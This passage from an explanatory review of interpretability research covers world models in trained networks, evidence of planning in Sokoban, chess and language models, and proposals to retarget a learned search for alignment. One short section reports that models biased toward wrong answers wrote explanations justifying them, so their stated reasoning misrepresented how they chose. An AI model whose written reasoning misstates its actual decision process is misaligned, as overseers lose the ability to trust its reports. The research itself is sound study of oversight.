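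The network appears to find legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and individual neurons in just three layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it doesn't.

The design of the network may partly explain this. Nanda and colleagues point out that an eight-layer transformer can't update a board move by move through a game of up to 60 moves. They also found that from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. With few empty squares left, simpler cues may be enough. But editing the network's internal board late in the game still cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler cues.

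The local rules don't undermine the evidence from the edits, which concerns how the network uses the board after computing it. They do limit the claim about structure, because Othello-GPT has an editable model of the present state but there is no evidence that it has an equally editable model of the rules. An engineer can change one disc and get the right new predictions. To make the network play a variant in which diagonal lines don't count, she might have to edit hundreds of neurons, since probably no single part represents diagonals.

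### The geometry of beliefs

The moves in an Othello game determine the board position, but in many environments an observer can only assign probabilities to hidden states. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer's activations contain these probabilities.

One of their examples is a process that produces 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts in the middle doesn't know which step comes next. Let η be the observer's belief, a list of the probabilities of the three steps. After the observer sees a symbol x, the new belief is

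η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of producing x and moving to each next step, and **1** is a column of ones. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

If the first two symbols are 0 and 1, the observer can infer that the next symbol is the random one. If they are 1 and 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next symbol is 0 with probability one half, but the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and is 0 with probability one quarter in the second. A network that kept only its prediction for the next symbol could not tell these cases apart.

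The researchers trained a transformer on a different process with three hidden states, in which the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They found a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activations that reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the data also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone could not have produced the fractal.

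In another process, many of the 36 possible beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between beliefs in the network's activations matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but matched the distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The researchers had to combine the activations of all layers to recover this geometry, because the last layer alone did not contain it.

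Shai and colleagues found relations among internal states that mirror relations among beliefs, which is half of the structure claim. Testing the other half means changing the activations from those that represent one belief to those that represent another, and checking whether the network's later predictions change as the formula requires.

### An impossible map of Manhattan

Researchers can also test for structure by examining only a network's outputs. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that checking whether each next step is legal is too lenient. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000. A program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it has no information about the board.

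Their alternative uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory, which implies that two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. For example, a delivery robot can make the same moves from the lab whether it arrived through the office or the store. The *compression* test checks whether a network accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The *distinction* test checks whether the network can identify continuations that are possible from one state but not from another.

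They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. The results depended heavily on the routes in the training data:

| | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression score (best is 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score, recall (best is 1) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
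| Valid trips without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid trips with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid trips with a 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

The compression test is strict, because a network fails on a pair of histories if just one of 30 sampled continuations doesn't match. The detour test is more practical. It replaces the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, and the network has to find its way from there. The shortest routes in the training data average just under 40 turns, so if each turn has a 1 per cent chance of being replaced, about a third of such trips would include a detour. The share of valid trips fell by 30 percentage points at that rate, so nearly every diverted trip failed. The probe's success on ordinary trips did not predict these failures.

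Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by each network's routes. Even the map from the network trained on random walks included streets with impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. The network's mistakes were therefore not just random errors in using an accurate map.

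More data didn't help by itself. A third network learned from over ten times as many trips, which followed slightly varied shortest routes, but only 52 per cent of the trips it generated were valid at the 1 per cent detour rate. Variety seems to matter more, as the Othello results also suggest. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and 97 per cent of its games stayed legal when the researchers replaced about one move in ten. A version trained on championship games scored 0.00, and only 5 per cent of its games stayed legal. Nanda and colleagues made their edits to the version trained on random games, so the network that passed the editing test also passed the behavioural ones.

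### Orbits without gravity

A network may also be asked to apply what it has learned to a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until its predictions of position had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which according to Newton is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

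where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough. Instead, its predicted forces were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best described these forces in five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. In one of them, the force depended on a cosine of one mass and not on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

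They ran a similar test on Othello. They assigned random labels to boards, trained networks on a few of them, and checked whether two games that led to the same board received the same label. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained networks tended to give different boards the same label if the same moves were legal on both.

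This result is compatible with the editing experiments because the tests measure different things. The edits show that a network uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves. The transfer test shows which information the network relies on when it learns something new. Its activations may also contain other information, such as the order of the moves, so a network could have an editable board representation and still fail the transfer test. The failure still matters to anyone who expects a network to apply its model to tasks it wasn't trained on.

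The orbit result also depends on which model the researchers look for. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the input format. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 symbols, with no indication of which symbols were neighbours. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the network's encoding of them with an R² of only 0.86, and the recovered points for a circular orbit formed four blurred clouds. A network that represents distances this badly would have difficulty computing a force that depends on distance.

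Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates. When a network could use 100 past positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The researchers call the first a Keplerian world model and the second a Newtonian one. The Keplerian networks predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy would not necessarily favour Newton's laws. A network can fail a test for Newtonian mechanics because it has a different model that works well for orbits. This evidence comes from probes, so researchers would still have to test the structure claim by changing the encoded force and checking whether the predicted path bends accordingly.

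### Language models in 2026

Most of these experiments use small networks trained on one subject so that researchers can compare the network with the true state of its environment. The evidence on general language models is less direct. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes earlier research as showing that transformers can learn game states and geographical coordinates but are fragile when the structure of a task changes.

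Some failures have disappeared quickly. In 2023, Kim and Schuster found that models trained only on text, with up to 175 billion parameters, could not keep track of which objects were in which boxes. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters can track entities, and that they do it better than people in naturalistic stories. The paper still calls the evidence for internal world models inconsistent across domains.

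Language models still have difficulty predicting the effects of changes. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests current models on simulated worlds with many agents. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities but scored below chance at inferring traits. Most models predicted the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance, but nearly all estimated its size less accurately than a baseline that assumed no effect. The models also often mispredicted intermediate states when their final answers were accurate. Good forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a language model represents what an action would change. A model that answers questions about interventions badly might still have such a representation and fail to use it.

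### What a partial model allows

The experiments support specific claims about which parts of the environment a system models, in which situations, and which of its behaviours depend on the model. Alignment arguments usually make only the broader claim that "the system has a world model", and treat it as either true or false. Even a successful editing method sometimes fails. An average of 0.10 errors per edit means that up to one edit in ten leaves a wrong or missing move, and an engineer would want to know which edits those are before relying on the method.

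An inconsistent model can also be harder to correct and interpret. The taxi network trained on random walks can tell different places apart, but it often accepts different continuations after two routes to the same place. An engineer who corrected its record of a street after one route might therefore leave its behaviour after the other route unchanged. If overseers asked whether the network represents that street as open, the answer could depend on how the taxi got there. They could describe what the network does after each route, but the network might not contain a single map.

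## Evidence that trained networks plan

A network can hold an editable model and still choose its actions by a fixed rule, as the map robot does. To show that a network plans, researchers also have to show that it represents future actions or states before they happen, that it judges candidate plans by their predicted consequences, and that changing the represented plan changes what it does. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) use similar conditions for agents without a built-in model, and accept any method of predicting a plan's consequences.

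People use "planning" for computations in three places. A network can look ahead within one forward pass, a single run through its layers from input to output. A recurrent network, which carries activations from one step to the next, can extend and revise a plan over several steps. A reasoning model, a language model trained to produce intermediate steps before it answers, can write out a plan in its text. The most complete evidence of planning comes from recurrent networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

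### Routes in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network and trained it on tasks like this with model-free methods. Its hidden state has the same layout as the board, so each square has its own activations. The version in the later studies has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

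DRC behaved like a planner. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that it rivalled agents with explicit models, and that its solve rate rose by 4.7 per cent when it received the first position ten times before moving. Complicated heuristics might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues examined DRC's activations.

They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, in which direction, if any, the agent would next push a box off it. Other probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe received only the 32 activations at its own square and had just 160 parameters, so it had little capacity to compute a route itself. These probes did far better than similar ones that received the board instead of the activations. Together, their predictions usually form connected routes from boxes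 to targets.

Several of these routes grow at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level the decoded route first followed the obvious path, which was blocked, and then changed to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded routes became better predictions of what it later did. The board didn't change during those steps, so the improvement came from further computation.

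To test whether the routes guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent takes by default, and a long one. They edited the activations g at chosen squares by adding the vector w that a probe had learned for a given answer:

g′ = g + w.

The researchers added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the edit as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

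| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, learned vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edit supplied only the first step of the long route, so the agent had to find the rest. Random vectors of similar size often worked too, and their success varied widely, so the result for boxes in layer 1 is fairly weak. The result for boxes in layer 3 is much stronger.

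### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues reverse-engineered much of another DRC network and found that they could read its plan without probes. Each of the network's 96 channels holds one number per square. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high number on a square generally means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. When they stopped these channels from carrying information from one move to the next, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

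Suppose a box has to go two squares down and two squares right. The network first marks pushes next to the box and next to the target. Small sets of weights, called plan extension kernels, then extend each mark by one square. For example, a "push right" mark produces another on the square to its right, where the box would be after the push. Other kernels add turns. Walls produce negative numbers. The same kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, so another route can emerge.

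If a box can still go either down then right or right then down, the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other's marks on the box's square until only the stronger mark remains. When the researchers cut the connections between those two channels, both routes stayed active.

The kernels encode where a push would move the box, which is part of a transition function. Model-free training therefore produced a partial model of the dynamics, which the network uses to construct and reject routes. The researchers could also predict the effect of changing the kernels. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they strengthened the kernels by a factor of 1.4.

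This meets the planning claim, although the network compares routes more crudely than the search robot does, without counting pushes. It tends to choose short routes because they connect box and target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Training penalized the agent 0.1 points per step, but the path channels don't store a penalty for each route.

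### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with an external search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which picks a move in a single forward pass through 15 layers. The study uses about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

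For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered version of the board on which Leela preferred a different move. They then copied the activations for one square from Leela's run on the altered board into its run on the original. The effect was unusually large when they copied the activations for the destination square of the third move, which is the player's reply to the opponent's response. In layer 10, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Copying the activations for the most influential unrelated square lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

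One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often moved it from the third move's square to the first move's. A probe could also predict the third move's destination square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained copy of the network. Jenner and colleagues concluded that Leela looks ahead in some positions, but they did not test whether it compares different lines of play.

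Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two first moves. Disturbing Leela's activations at the square of the third move in one line often made it favour the other line. This could happen if Leela compared the two lines, but also if it had memorised two patterns that each supported a different move. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was hard to decode. The effects depended strongly on the type of position, and Cruz could not determine whether they came from planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

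Leela can also find the right move and then play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. The network still showed the signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, and cutting the link from the third move to the first made the correct move less likely. In 68.3 per cent of them Leela chose a quiet move, although most of the solutions required a sacrifice.

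Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. When they edited a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. In a general set, the same edit also let Leela solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than restore moves Leela had already found. The experiments still show that look-ahead can influence a choice without determining it, so predicting Leela's move from its look-ahead alone would give the wrong answer in these positions.

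### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but in 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes selects a rhyme before it starts a line, rather than when it reaches the end. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line.

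When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed as well. They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

Later studies disagree about how common this is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, call implicit planning universal, after finding it in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They changed the rhyme by editing activations at the end of the first line. They also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in that word. It produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which shows that the earlier words in the second line already led toward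 that rhyme.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about Gemma-2-2B. The model followed the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" affected its output only at the last word. On programming tasks it sometimes did plan. In a sorting command, it wrote a comma so that it could write the number 1 later. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "1", it closed the bracket instead.

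In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and earlier words that lead up to it. For example, a representation of "accountant" must also cause the model to write "an" beforehand. Among the Qwen-3 models they analysed, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably planned in this way. Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. When writing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

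Where researchers intervene explains part of the disagreement. Ma and Rui (2026) found in *Where's the Plan?* that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, whereas replacing the activations at the last word of the first line worked well.

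These two models seem to refer back to the last word of the first line as they write. Editing that word changes their information about which sound to match, so the effect of the edit doesn't show that they have selected a word in advance. Maar and colleagues' test with the missing word is compatible with this, because a model can prepare for a sound without having selected a word.

Even the results for Claude don't establish that the model plans. They show that it represents a target and writes towards it, but not that it chooses between "rabbit" and "habit" by working out how a line ending in each would run.

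### Plans in a reasoning model's text

A model can write out a plan that lists its options and their expected consequences, so overseers can read the comparison without a probe. Writing the plan also lets the model do more computation than a single forward pass allows. Maar and colleagues cite the objection that a system that spends constant time on each token can't reason in a principled way. The constant time limits what a model can work out for a single token, but a model that writes a thousand tokens can use each intermediate result in the next step.

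However, the text may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models then wrote explanations that justified it. Later work found similar behaviour in reasoning models. The answer must have influenced the explanation before the model stated the answer, so these results are evidence of planning in the activations, but also evidence against treating the text as a record of how the model chose.

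Researchers can test whether a model's written plan affects its actions by editing the plan. Suppose a delivery robot run by a language model writes that the door between the office and the lab is shut, so it will go via the store. If someone changes "shut" to "open" and the robot still goes via the store, the written reason did not determine its route. If the robot changes route, the text affects its action, though the model might still have chosen the original route before it wrote anything. Finding out would require intervening on the model's activations before it starts writing.

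### Planning or learned heuristics

The results might also come from a large stock of learned heuristics. A chess network could play a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, because it recognises the shape on the board. It could also recall a whole combination as one pattern. A probe would then find the third move in the network's activations, and disturbing that representation would make the first move less likely, although the network had not worked out any consequences.

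A network that benefits from extra time may still be using a set of heuristics, since these can also take several steps to settle on an answer. Better evidence comes from cases where the network has to combine its predictions in a new way. The Sokoban agent completed routes after an edit gave it only the first step, and Bush and colleagues show examples in which it revised its plan when walls appeared or disappeared. Taufeeque and colleagues also identified the weights that extend a route and those that reject it. Each of these weights implements a simple local rule, but together they work out a route for the current board.

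The chess evidence is less decisive. Cruz found that the same attention head handles similar patterns at moves one to three, three to five and five to seven, which suggests a reusable step rather than a separate heuristic for each depth. Cruz proposes testing such networks on chess with slightly different rules. Researchers could also edit the attention heads that follow a knight's moves to match a new rule. If Leela uses these heads to work out the consequences of moves, its choices should change to fit the new rule, whereas if it relies on memorised combinations, they would still fit the old one.

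None of these studies shows a search procedure that works across different kinds of problem. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their network as a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning, but its procedure consists of rules for moving in four directions on a grid. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Leela uses partly different attention heads for checkmates and for other positions. In the language model Gemma2 9B, the two heads most important for carrying a planned rhyme contribute little when the model plans the answer to a question.

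## Retargeting a learned search

If a trained network plans, it plans towards some target, and engineers who found that target might be able to replace it with a better one. John Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). The proposal addresses *inner alignment*, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the target its developers chose, but not *outer alignment*, the problem of choosing a good target.

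### The proposal

Wentworth makes two assumptions. Training has produced a general-purpose search inside the system, and the system has an internal concept that would make a good target. His candidates include human values, what the user intends, and corrigibility, which is roughly a readiness to accept correction. Engineers then take three steps:

1. They identify the system's internal concept for the target they want.
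2. They identify the search process.
3. They rewire the search, or overwrite its input, so that it looks for plans that satisfy the concept.

Suppose training has produced a household robot that searches for plans its owner will rate highly. Its world model now includes a concept of what the owner wants, because that concept helps predict the ratings. The engineers would retarget the search by making that concept its objective instead of the ratings.

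Wentworth thinks retargeting the search would completely eliminate the inner alignment problem, because engineers would set the target themselves. He expects that they would probably have to compose the target from the system's concepts instead of finding it ready-made. He also expects them to have to repeat the retargeting during training, so that a half-formed search with a bad target doesn't become dangerous before they retarget it. He guesses that "user intention" is easier to express in a system's concepts than "human values". He wouldn't trust the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

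### What Wentworth means by search

*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), Wentworth's follow-up, defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. The search takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It doesn't have to solve every problem, and gathering information and carrying out the plan are separate abilities. Many readers had taken "search" to mean generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, which Wentworth calls "babble and prune".

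His example is a trip to the grocery store. A busy person has many stores to choose from but few free hours, so they pick the time first and then a store near where they will be. Frozen food has to go straight home, so the trip should come at the end of the day. Each constraint rules out many plans at once, so the person never has to imagine most of them.

Search can also divide a problem into smaller ones. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a path-finding program finds routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, by running the same procedure with a different destination. A*, a standard algorithm of this kind, always explores next from the place n with the lowest value of

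f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the length of the best route found so far to n, and h(n) estimates the distance that remains. A program can obtain the estimate by *relaxing* the problem, which means ignoring some of its constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance

h(n) = √((xₙ − x_T)² + (yₙ − y_T)²),

where (x_T, y_T) is the location of the target. The target is a variable in this formula, so anyone who changes the target changes the estimate as well. Wentworth expects most useful heuristics to be like this. They depend on the environment, for example on whether time is scarce, but much less on the goal.

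His reason for expecting training to produce such a search is a version of the simplicity-bias argument and is just as conjectural. He adds that if a solution needs few parameters, the others can vary freely, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one. A search that calls itself on subproblems also needs a way to receive a new target each time, which makes it more likely that engineers could retarget it.

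### Two robots in a corridor

A hypothetical corridor has eleven rooms, numbered 0 to 10. A robot starts in room 5, and a slot in its memory holds the number of its target room, 10. Before each move, the robot uses a map to work out which rooms it could reach within three moves. It scores each one by its distance from the target, |room − target|, and takes a step towards the room with the lowest score. From room 5 it can reach rooms 2 to 8. Room 8 has the lowest score, so the robot moves right, and it repeats this process until it reaches room 10.

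An engineer now overwrites the 10 with a 0. Room 2 is two rooms from the new target and room 8 is eight, so the robot turns left and arrives after five moves. Changing one number is enough, because every part of the planner that uses the goal reads it from the slot.

Another robot has the same map and looks equally far ahead, but in training its target was always room 10. It uses the slot only to check whether it can reach the target within three moves. If it can't, it steps towards the reachable room with the highest value in a stored table. Training filled this table with values rising from 0 for room 0 to 10 for room 10. As long as the slot holds 10, the two robots behave identically.

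If the engineer writes 0 in this robot's slot, the robot still goes from room 5 to room 8 and then on to room 10, where it stays. The edit works only if the robot starts in room 1, 2 or 3. An engineer who tested the edit only from room 2 would conclude that she had retargeted the robot.

She also has to rewrite the table. In a corridor she can reverse it, but in most environments, working out how promising each situation is for a new goal is a large part of learning to pursue that goal. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* makes this point about the chess engine Stockfish, which speeds up its search with heuristics for winning. Neither those heuristics nor its tables of solved endgames would help it maximise its number of pawns instead.

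Both corridor robots use a map to work out where their moves lead and choose their moves on that basis, so both satisfy the planning claim. The proposal therefore needs more than the planning claim.

### What the proposal presupposes

For the edit to work as intended, all of the following must be true:

- The system contains a planning process.
- It uses the same process for different goals.
- The target has a place of its own, which engineers can change without damaging the rest.
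- That place accepts the concepts of the world model.
- The wanted concept is in the world model, and engineers can identify it.
- Nothing else in the system restores the old target.

There is good evidence that some networks plan, especially those trained on Sokoban. But the Sokoban experiments changed the network's route, not its goal. There is less evidence that networks use the same process for different goals, and the chess network Leela uses some different components for checkmates than for other positions.

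### The exchange with Rohin Shah

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, called the proposal an interesting baseline but doubted that capable systems would contain a retargetable search. He regards this as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments for it. He also argued that search takes a lot of computation. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might well choose the best of ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is generating good candidates. For example, if a delivery robot generates ten routes to the lab and an engineer changes the final test to "reaches the store", the robot will at best choose a route to the lab that happens to pass the store.

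Wentworth objected that Shah seemed to be thinking of brute-force search, and pointed to A*. Shah answered that A* needs a heuristic, and that a powerful system's heuristics would be highly specific to its goal. Shah added that an engineer would have to replace the heuristics too, and that it wasn't clear how. Wentworth replied that relaxation can generate heuristics automatically for a wide variety of goals.

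They turned out to be picturing different systems. Shah had pictured a system that consists entirely of a search with one built-in goal. Training is likely to fill such a system with shortcuts for that goal, as it did with the table in the corridor. Wentworth had pictured something closer to a system that calls a search as a subroutine, with different targets at different times, so the search can't be tied to a single goal. But Shah pointed out that some other part of the system must be choosing the targets. He asked why training hadn't already replaced that part with a fixed concept of reward, if engineers could replace it with a fixed concept such as "user intent" without crippling the system.

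Wentworth answered that engineers should retarget only the "outermost call", the one that starts the search, and let the search set its own subproblems. Suppose room 0 in the corridor is locked and the key is in room 7. A robot that can search recursively first sets its target to 7, fetches the key, and then sets its target to 0. If an engineer fixes the target at 0, the robot walks to the locked door and stays there. To retarget the robot, she has to change the goal that led it to look for the key, and in a trained network she would first have to distinguish that goal from the subgoals.

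Shah accepted that a learned program could be built this way and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He did expect further problems in the details, and he still thought real systems would be tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor role.

They also disagreed about whether an adult human could be retargeted. Shah doubted that this would be easy, even for someone who fully understood the brain and could edit it. Wentworth thought it was basically possible, since people already take on almost arbitrary jobs. He gave the example of a colleague who had built a prototype office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. He added that most people seldom use this ability and mostly act "out of cache", and that someone with a hardwired target would be quite unlike a normal human.

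The colleague's record is good evidence that people use the same planning ability for many goals. It is weaker evidence that a person's overall aims are stored in one separate place. The colleague presumably took on each task for other reasons, such as believing in the organisation's work, and those reasons could be spread over many habits and feelings. An engineer who wanted to change the outermost call would have to find those reasons first.

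Wentworth responded to the Stockfish objection by arguing that such specialised systems wouldn't be generally intelligent, and that general systems pose most of the risk. The reader answered that general systems are also better at some goals than others. People can pursue status or build large iron cubes, but they have much more practice at pursuing status. A system retargeted at human values might therefore pursue them badly and lose out to systems that kept their original goals. How much this matters depends on how fierce the competition is. Another commenter thought that pursuing human values inefficiently would be good enough if people could retarget all the relevant systems.

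Reasoning models later revived the argument, since they get better results by using more computation on each problem. Shah kept his view, arguing that thinking longer is very different from having an explicitly represented goal that someone could swap for another. He agreed that anyone can retarget a language model by changing its prompt. But this works only if the rest of the system adopts the prompt as its goal, and alignment proposals are meant for the case where it might not.

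### Redirecting a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues redirected a trained network by changing a single activation. The network steers a mouse through mazes, and in training it received a reward for reaching cheese that was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

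The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the two. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it reaches the cheese. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. It mattered even when the number of steps stayed the same, though a planner that only counted steps would ignore it.

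About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. In eleven of these channels, the high values visibly moved when the researchers moved the cheese. When they set a single activation in one of those eleven to a large positive value, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze.

They also replaced the values in all eleven channels with values from other mazes. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

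The edits gave only partial control over where the mouse went. For each square, the researchers calculated the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to it. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.695 per move, the chance of making ten correct moves in a row is less than 3 per cent, although the mouse could still arrive after a few wasted moves. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

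None of these experiments shows that the network compares routes. An engineer can redirect any rule that takes a location as its input. The map robot's fixed rule never compares routes, but the robot also goes to the store if an engineer writes "store" in its destination slot. The corridor robot with the stored table does plan, yet from most rooms it does not head for its new target. So whether a system can be redirected is not good evidence of whether it plans, or vice versa.

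It is also unclear whether the edit changed the network's goal. In the comments on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier post about the same project, a reader asked why the researchers described the edited channel as part of a motivation instead of a belief about where the cheese is. If it is a belief, the edit gives the network a false belief and leaves its goal unchanged. One researcher replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse to the cheese, and that any motivation will turn out to be made of operations that don't look like motives.

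Both descriptions fit the same experiments, but the reader's distinction matters in practice. False beliefs redirect a simple system predictably, but when a system makes complicated plans, it is hard to tell which false belief would produce the desired behaviour. If an engineer swaps the lab and the store on a delivery robot's map, parcels for the lab go to the store, but parcels for the store also go to the lab. The researcher agreed and didn't think retargeting the search was very practical for artificial general intelligence.

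The project also found no single place in the network that represented the target. Different channels seemed to trigger different cheese-seeking computations, each under slightly different conditions. Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as redundant and distributed.

### Later attempts

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) divides retargeting into two problems: finding the parts of the agent that set the target of its search, and knowing what to write there.

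*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes an attempt to retarget a small agent in an open-ended environment. Linear probes found no information about goals in the agent's activations beyond what its observations already contained. The researcher concluded that the agent had no explicit goals to overwrite. The result is not quite decisive, because a probe has nothing to predict when an objective never changes, even if the weights encode it.

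Changing the weights did work. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on other objectives and transplanted between 500 and 50,000 of their 5,000,000 weights into the original. The original then did as well on the new objectives as the copies. *Searching for Goals*, another account of the study, concludes that the agent has goal-dependent reflexes, which engineers can partly retarget, but no long-range goal-directed reasoning.

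The transplant changed at most 1 per cent of the weights, so few weights were specific to the goal. But it doesn't replace training, because someone first has to train an agent on the new objective. The 50,000 weights might contain new heuristics as well as a new target, much as the engineer in the corridor had to change both the slot and the table.

### Writing the target in the system's own concepts

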